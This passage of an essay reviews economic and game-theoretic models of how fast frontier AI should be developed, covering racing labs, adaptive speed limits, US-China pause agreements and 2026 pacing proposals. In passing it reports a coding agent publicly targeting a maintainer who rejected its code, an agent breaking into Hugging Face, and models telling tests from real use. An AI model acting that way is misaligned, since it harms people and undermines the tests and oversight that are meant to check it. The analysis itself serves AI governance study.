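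Bostrom thinks the effects of people's concern for others might roughly cancel out, since old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. Häggström points out that this covers only people alive now. He also suspects that most people, if asked whether they would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a 1,000-year life, would find the question absurd. Overriding that reaction on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalism.

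The forum participants disagreed about how much people care about the distant future, which is a factual question. Habryka argued that existing people do care about what comes after them, and that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and much further for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on the present population and often leave debts to later ones. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. But as habryka answered, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. In the earlier calculation, even a small concern for the future is enough to lengthen the delays.

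Habryka also argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity might not have survived. The comparison is a little unfair, because those earlier gambles had almost no chance of success, while Bostrom's conclusion depends on superintelligence having a real one. But it shows the problem with considering only the lifespans of people alive today. If medieval alchemists had found an elixir that had a 10 percent chance of letting everyone alive live 1,400 years and otherwise killed them all, drinking it would have raised their life expectancy to 140 years, despite a 90 percent chance of human extinction.

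Bostrom told the critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views and is worth studying separately. Häggström calls this kind of defence a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism. The paper states its restriction to the person-affecting view early on and again in its conclusion, and denies that it supports any particular policy. Even so, hurried readers will probably remember the surgery analogy and the slogan. Häggström fears that policymakers will take the paper literally, and names Amodei as someone it might encourage.

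Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. In the same discussion, one participant argued that a government that forcibly holds back medical progress harms the patients who die as a result. Another replied that these patients lose a benefit they were never owed, whereas a reckless launch kills people who would otherwise have lived. Most legal and moral traditions treat killing as worse than failing to rescue, which favours waiting when the expected deaths from waiting and launching are close. That distinction becomes harder to rely on as the launch risk falls. If that risk dropped to 0.1 percent, the expected deaths from a launch would be about eight million, fewer than ordinary causes now kill in two months.

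## How fast should one go while the danger is unknown?

Jones's planner knows the hazard rate, and most of Bostrom's decision-makers know how dangerous a launch would be. Governments know neither, but they can learn. They can speed up later if the danger proves small, but may be unable to undo fast progress if it proves large. This is a reason for caution even when a technology looks worthwhile on average. But it only holds if governments can learn about the danger while they wait, and some dangers are discovered only when people use the technology.

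### The dilemma of control

In 1980 the historian of science David Collingridge described the problem in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, people know too little about a technology's harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's remedies included choosing technologies that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available. A few companies build frontier AI in enormous data centres, which goes against much of this advice.

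*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) similarly concludes that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

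Governments have often managed without knowing the danger in advance. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up, and that regulation eventually caught up. But the article counts this as a success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

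### When waiting brings the news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) calculates how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In its model, each sector starts with an old technology, whose productivity Q_O grows at a rate of g_O a year, and can switch to a new one, whose productivity Q_N grows faster, at g_N. The new technology has a probability μ of causing a disaster, which would arrive at a rate of λ a year. Sectors using the new technology when the disaster strikes suffer damage of δ times the new technology's output, and each has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

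If the new technology suits all sectors equally well and ρ is the discount rate, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output now, and the right side is the chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector, multiplied by the cost of being trapped from then on. If sectors could always switch back, η would be zero, and they should all switch as soon as the new technology became more productive. When they might be trapped, gradual adoption is better. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so sectors with little to lose should go first and the others should follow as μ falls.

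In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ, the probability that the technology is dangerous, starts at 20 percent. If it is dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, half of the sectors would be trapped, and damage ranges from one to five times output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent. With a discount rate of 4 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

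Here, a more productive technology should be adopted more slowly because the damage grows with its capabilities. At a 4 percent discount rate, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount, compared with 500 times if it grows by 3.8 percent. The benefits also come later, so a short delay loses little of their total value.

This result is fragile because 3.8 percent is close to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 6 percent, with everything else unchanged, the same condition gives about 31 years for the slower-growing technology and 24 for the faster-growing one. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the result also reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

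How long to wait also depends on how soon a disaster would happen if the technology were dangerous. If a disaster took two years on average instead of 20, full adoption of the slower-growing technology would take about 12 years instead of 40. If it took 20 years, people would learn almost nothing during a fast takeoff, because eighteen months without a disaster would lower μ, the probability that the technology is dangerous, only from 20 to 19 percent.

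### When only use brings the news

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger as time passes, however little anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows how much the optimal rate of adoption depends on this assumption. His model has two periods. If society learns by doing, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If it learns from lab tests, that chance is fixed, however many people use the technology.

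Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first, and lab tests detect half of all harmful technologies. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt in the first period. Some solution formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft contain slips, so these figures are calculated from the model's payoffs.

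| How society learns | Can it undo adoption? | 20% chance of harm | 27% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | Yes or no | All | None |
| By doing | Yes | All | All |
| By doing | No | 69% | 45% |
| In the lab | Yes | All | None yet |
| In the lab | No | None yet | None yet |

With a 27 percent chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.08 on average in the first period but shows whether the technology is safe. Society can then keep a safe technology and abandon a harmful one, which makes full adoption worth 0.58 overall. The advice to wait therefore reverses when a harm shows up only in use and society can undo adoption. If adoption is permanent, a partial trial is best in this example. *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) similarly finds that gradual investment can be best when investing more speeds up learning.

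Which case applies to AI depends on the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. That seems right, although Acemoglu and Lensman give AI in schools as an example of adoption that may be impossible to reverse.

For the most dangerous capabilities, it is much better to learn about the risks from lab tests than from real use. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests less informative. If a model has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, passing tests that detect half of all harmful models lowers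 that chance to 11 percent. If the tests detect only a tenth of harmful models, passing lowers it to 18 percent.

### A speed limit that adapts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology whose level can rise but never fall. Higher levels bring society larger gains if the technology is good and larger losses if it is bad. Society can learn which it is by raising the level or by letting time pass. Some news requires both, such as a side effect that appears only after years at a high level.

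A firm chooses the level. It knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble, because it bears only part of the harm or captures a large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what else the firm knows or how much more willing it is to gamble. It therefore looks for the rule with the best worst-case expected result for society, across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences that would make it more willing to gamble.

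The best rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it would learn along the way, and uses that path as a ceiling at each date. The firm can choose any level up to the ceiling without paying anything, but it cannot go higher. The next ceiling can rise after good news or stay where it is after bad news.

The proof has two parts. The first is that the firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't, in which case no tax or restriction can do better than direct control by the regulator. So no rule can guarantee a better result than direct control.

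The speed limit guarantees at least as much. A firm that always goes up to the limit follows the regulator's own path. A firm that stays below it must expect to benefit from holding back, either because it has seen bad news or because it wants to be able to stop later. Since the firm is more willing to gamble than society is, any reason good enough for the firm to hold back is also good enough for society. Formally, society's gain from the lower level is at least a fixed multiple of the firm's gain.

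For example, suppose a technology can run at level 0, 1 or 2 for two years and has a 30 percent chance of being bad. Each level adds 1 a year to society's welfare if the technology is good and subtracts 2 if it is bad. Running it at level 1 or above for a year reveals which it is. The firm gets all the gains and bears half the harm, and nobody discounts the second year.

The regulator would choose level 1 in the first year and then move to level 2 only if the technology proved good. Society's expected welfare would be 0.1 in the first year and 0.8 in the second. An unregulated firm would go straight to level 2, for a total expected welfare of 0.4. The regulator could limit the firm to level 1 in the first year, or charge it a fee of 0.15 for reaching level 2 in that year. The table shows society's expected welfare, excluding the fee.

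| Rule | Firm knows nothing extra | Firm has a weak private test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Fee of 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Adaptive speed limit | 0.90 | 1.02 |

The private test detects a bad technology one time in ten. When the test finds nothing, the firm lowers its estimate of the danger only from 30 to 28 percent, but that is enough to make it pay the fee and go straight to level 2. Under the speed limit, the test can only help, because the firm stays at level 0 when the test finds a problem. If time alone revealed whether the technology was good, the regulator would set the first year's limit at level 0, and society's expected payoff would be 1.4.

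Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), finds that rules without this guarantee can do extremely badly when an absence of bad news makes the firm mildly optimistic. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also find that taxes on expected harm are not enough, partly because regulators can't observe what developers expect. They propose a trial release where needed, and then the regulator decides whether to allow full release.

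Among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Firms therefore gain nothing by holding out for a better rule. The results also hold if waiting gives society time to make a bad technology safe, though how quickly safety research could do that is uncertain too.

The guarantee holds whatever the firm knows or wants, but it takes the regulator's own estimate of the danger as given, so it doesn't cover the case where the technology is more dangerous than the regulator thinks. If the chance of a bad technology in the example were really 60 percent, following the regulator's path would lose 1.2 on average, and the right limit would be zero. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

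### When the bad news is fatal

In Gans's model, a risky trial can be worthwhile because society stops if it discovers harm. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be left to stop. If the harm were permanent, the full trial in the example with a 27 percent chance of harm would lose 0.15 instead of gaining 0.58, and extinction would be far worse than the damage assumed there. Surviving a risky step can still justify taking the next one.

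Acemoglu and Lensman's model treats damage as lost output that extra output elsewhere can offset, which they note may not hold for existential risk. Their figure of 40 to 60 years is therefore not an estimate of how long to wait to avoid extinction. They did base the 20 percent starting probability on a survey of AI experts about existential risk, but they doubled the median estimate to include less serious misuse.

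An adaptive speed limit could still work if waiting, testing or lower levels of the technology revealed the danger. But if the danger appeared suddenly at some unknown level, there might be no sign of it at lower levels. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. That judgement is reasonable for harms that grow steadily with capability, but the lack of significant harm so far is much weaker evidence about an AI that would be harmless until it could escape human control.

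Computer scientists face a similar problem when designing systems that learn by trial and error. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, points out that standard methods encourage optimism about untried actions, which makes little sense when a single mistake could be irreparable. Plaut's learner can instead abstain and receive a safe reward of zero. Similarly, a government could refuse to permit the next model until there was evidence, obtained without using the model, that it was safe.

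### Smaller incidents as warnings

Less serious accidents might reveal the danger in time. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, nuclear power and aviation became safer partly because operators tracked minor failures and used them to learn about severe ones. These industries also benefited from standardised designs and a fairly small number of competent operators who shared what they learned.

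If warnings occur at a rate of w a year and catastrophes at a rate of c, the chance that a warning comes first is w/(w + c). That is 91 percent if warnings are ten times as common as catastrophes, and 50 percent if they are equally common. If faster progress doubled both rates, a warning would be just as likely to come first but would leave less time to respond.

AI incidents are common, but most provide little evidence about loss of control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a database that recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests a system for deciding which incidents deserve international attention. Under that system, a coding agent that researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution warranted only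 an alert, while signs of psychological distress among about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users warranted escalation. That makes sense if the aim is to limit present harm. Someone looking for early signs of AI escaping control should probably pay more attention to the coding agent, and to the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* treats an absence of incidents as only weak evidence that restrictions can be relaxed, because safety under the restrictions may not continue without them. It also warns that someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could deliberately cause incidents. A speed limit that rose automatically after a year without incidents would therefore be a mistake. Near misses and independent tests of the next model would be better guides.

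Even a clear warning helps only if developers respond to it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence. It predicts that a limited disaster would do little to slow the race unless the disaster changed what the competitors stood to gain or lose, for instance by making them liable for the damage.

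## How does rivalry between developers and countries change the trade-off?

A planner who sets one speed for everyone can weigh all the danger against all the benefits. A company in a race gets the rewards of winning for itself, while a catastrophe would harm everyone, so competitors may all move faster than any of them would if it had no rivals.

Suppose two companies, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. If they move at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, it has a 90 percent chance. The risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if both go slowly, 20 percent if one hurries and 35 percent if both do. The table shows their expected payoffs, with A's first.

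| | B goes slowly | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 47.5, 47.5 | 8, 72 |
| A hurries | 72, 8 | 32.5, 32.5 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 24.5 by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry. This leaves each of them 15 worse off than if both had gone slowly and makes a catastrophe seven times as likely.

These payoffs leave out how much the people running the companies value their own lives. Hurrying always adds 15 percentage points of risk, so if they valued survival at more than about 163, or 1.6 times the prize, both companies would go slowly even without an agreement. For people who want to live, racing makes sense only if the prize is very large or they believe hurrying adds little risk.

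### What the racers know about each other

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

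If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. More teams or more enmity therefore make a disaster more likely, and a higher μ makes it less likely. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

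| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk here because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent. When μ and e are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

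### Does it matter how many compete?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

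A firm can have reason to race for AGI even when winning has a negative expected value. Suppose AGI carries a 30 percent risk of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and the winner gains 20 if there is no catastrophe. Winning is then worth −16 on average. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI expects −30, whereas one that races with an even chance of winning expects −23. Both firms would still prefer that nobody built AGI, since each would then get 0.

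More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can also reduce the risk when there are few firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, these firms can spend more on both safety and speed. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers.

Polborn (2025) had earlier reached a different result with another model, in which additional players reduce recklessness. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and only the most reckless one determines which levels of activity are possible in equilibrium. The claim that competition adds danger is therefore safer than the claim that each additional competitor does.

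*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how racing among three labs could affect the speed of AI takeoff and the risk of catastrophe. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, and a year's head start multiplies its odds of winning the prize against a given rival by 2.5. When the labs race, they devote 50 percent of their computing power to this research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule that maximises their joint payoff would cut the share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent.

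Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative risk by at least 0.0025. A racing lab would delay only if the month lowered risk by at least 0.083, 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 reflects ordinary impatience, 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.075 comes from the chance to take the prize from a rival.

But the model doesn't predict that labs will race this fast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to spend 50 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule would lower it to 3.8 percent, and a racing lab's threshold would be only about seven times that of the common rule. The common rule also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting.

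The risk in the main scenario is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four. If only one of three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the others cut their research spending from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Making every lab raise its safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of computing power lowers the risk only to 54 percent, partly because the labs respond by racing faster. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which includes safety audits but no speed limit, not to slow the race.

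If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so open source could slow the labs as much as the common rule would. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals.

### When fear of disaster stops the race

Greater danger can lead rivals to stop racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, up to 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster can happen only while the most advanced AI is ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on λ, an average of the hazard the firms would face if they raced forever.

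| Hazard λ | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety |

In the middle range, both firms would earn more by keeping pace with safety, but neither gains by slowing down if the other will race regardless. Above the upper limit, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival races. Below the lower limit, both firms prefer to race, but they count only their own lost profits, so the public might prefer that they didn't.

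Faster safety research lowers both limits. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.75, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a constant hazard of 0.9 no longer allows endless racing. Safety research can therefore make AI safer and also make restraint easier to sustain. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily as AI gets further ahead of safety, racing can persist even when safety research is almost as fast as AI development.

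Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the longest delay in noticing at which restraint can last is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten this delay by working inside AI companies.

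This seems to contradict the earlier finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous, but the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and can't react, while these firms can speed up if a rival does. AI companies revise their plans all the time, so the assumption that firms can react seems closer to reality, and openness about their progress probably helps more than it hurts.

### The case for staying ahead

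The same 2013 model also supports the opposite side of the debate, because a large lead lets a developer be careful without losing. When all capabilities are public, the winning team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to full safety. If e is 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 takes a 90 percent risk, while one ahead by 0.9 takes a 10 percent risk.

Slowing down can also let a less careful rival win. Suppose the leader's AI would carry a 20 percent risk of existential catastrophe and the rival's a 40 percent risk, and the rival has a 10 percent chance of finishing first. The total risk is 22 percent. If slowing down lowers the leader's risk to 15 percent but raises the rival's chance of finishing first to 40 percent, the total rises to 25 percent. In this example, slowing down reduces the total risk only if the rival's chance of finishing first stays below 28 percent.

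*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines rivalry between two countries. The follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. That source runs out as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped completely. If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and keeps doing safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent for a joint pause of the same length.

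Other rules that bind only the leading country do harm by raising the global risk. A monthly risk ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's AI from 75 to 65 percent when there is no rival, but it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent when a follower is racing. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower can then catch up using less safe AI. A pause at the start does much less harm because both countries' AI is still relatively weak.

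These results assume that the danger from both countries ends once either completes its takeoff, for example because the first to finish uses its AI to protect everyone. If the danger from the follower instead lasted until it finished too, a 24-month joint pause would leave a 79 percent risk instead of 7 percent. So the argument for staying ahead depends heavily on what the first country to finish can do about the follower's AI.

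A lead also has to last long enough to be useful. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads to the follower increases the time the follower needs to catch up from 12 to about 15 months. If the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer, the global risk falls from 29 to 18 percent. Better security at AI companies would therefore help a leader that intended to pause, but a lead would add far less safety if the leader never planned to slow down.

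### What Washington and Beijing say

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies backed a coordinated slowdown. President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were free to slow down without anyone's permission. Any of them could, but in most of these models a company that slows down alone lowers its chance of winning and removes only part of the danger.

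NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports that China's foreign ministry criticised fear-driven calls to curb AI and urged countries to develop it in an open and inclusive way. The ministry also warned that "vicious competition" could disrupt efforts to govern AI globally.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Xi told Trump that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks in November on AI's risks and benefits.

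On September 26, the day after the summit ended, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*. He said the United States led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". A lead that long would weaken the case against an American pause, because in Gan's scenario even a six-month lead leaves room for a 12-month pause.

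Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the United States and China would keep competing but expected to share methods for testing models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

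Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same article reported that Washington had tightened restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Guardrails could improve safety without slowing AI development, and Trump had already ruled out a slowdown.

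In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful", as quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. In November, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution still considered an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### Checking an agreement as computing power grows

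If the two governments agreed to pause, each would need to be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating before the follower overtakes the leader, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0.

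At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of detecting a cheating follower within the 12 months it needs to catch up is enough to make cheating no better than complying. But a follower that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so a government that feared a reckless rival would want much closer monitoring.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so their computing power keeps growing. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and needs less time to catch up, even though the gap between the two countries' AI hasn't changed. Inspectors then have to detect cheating faster, which costs more. With Gan's values, the fastest monitoring that both countries will pay for would take 18 months on average to detect cheating.

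| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Slowest average detection that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Under these assumptions, the agreement can last until about month 19. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, it can last only until month 11. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly month 32, while doubling the cost makes it impossible from the start. If the follower matches the leader's computing power but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement is possible only if monitoring is considerably cheaper. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" calls for a five-year pause.

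Requiring both countries to do the same safety research during the pause would make cooperation more valuable and could extend the agreement to month 25. Restrictions on the follower's chips could also help by slowing the growth of its computing power.

These dates depend on the assumed risks, though. When Gan replaces the illustrative risks with those of the 75 percent scenario, a race at the start of the pause would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than restart. The threat meant to deter cheating becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement then works only from month 6 to month 10. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, greater danger encourages restraint. The models differ because Gan's follower can gain a decisive advantage by cheating, so fear of a race may discourage the leader from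 responding more than it discourages the follower from cheating.

A treaty that also stopped both sides from adding computing power would keep the catch-up time from shrinking. Inspectors would then have to look for hidden chips as well as hidden training runs.

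## What would a deliberate slowdown buy, and could it backfire?

A slowdown does little good unless people use the extra time to make AI safer, and a badly run one could create new dangers. The question became practical in 2026 because some of the people who build the most advanced AI began asking for limits on their own work. Most of them want pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI improves without stopping it permanently.

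### What people proposed in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, has 1,386 signatories, all employees of leading AI companies. They include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It doesn't ask for a slowdown now.

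The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further with Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look*, co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox explain in a video about the plan that the economy would still roughly double every year.

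In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* added four options that the United States could adopt by itself.

| Option | Example | Drawback the group admits |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Most of the added time comes while AI is still fairly weak |
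| Older models for AI research | Only models at least nine months old | Auditors must recognise which work counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors may judge badly or give in to pressure |

Auditors can't easily tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish their safety research. A company that disguised capability work as safety work would then be sharing it with its competitors.

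In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in showed how badly this could go. He wants outside evaluators working inside every leading company, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because learning about alignment from the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers far more, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

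Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal and promised to let in outside evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed it but said research was unlikely to slow. Companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, he added, but that would slow only the spread of those capabilities.

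Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because a limit on progress could protect the leading companies' position while they kept earning money from existing models. Amodei himself says coordinated pacing would let them do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a company that sincerely feared losing to a careless rival would ask for the same thing, so the request is weak evidence of its motives.

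The details of a rule are better evidence of whether it favors the leading companies. Plan A would make companies disclose nearly everything except the models themselves, so the leaders would lose many of their secrets. Expensive audits that only the largest companies could afford would help the leaders instead. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI. That is a sensible answer to the suspicion that companies would set the pace to suit themselves, although governments would still depend on them for much of their information.

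### How an extra year could become safety

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates what such a delay might achieve. The model covers the 18 months that a full-speed takeoff would last. At full speed, labs give 45 percent of their computing power to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Their total computing power doubles every six months.

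Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against all later models as well as the current one. The hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · v] · e^(−S)

Here F is the level of capability and v is the speed at which it rises. The first term, h(F), is the state risk of running a model that capable, and k(F)·v is the transition risk of developing a stronger one. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves both risks. A month of safety research with the usual 5 percent of computing power reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Putting all computing power into safety makes knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast, because returns diminish.

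A regulator promises to keep the hazard rate below 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, and to delay every level of capability by no more than 12 months. The limit is 12 months because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

It may be impossible for any rule to keep both promises. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Reaching the ceiling would take 5.8 halvings of the hazard. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety research, so the work needs at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months is too short.

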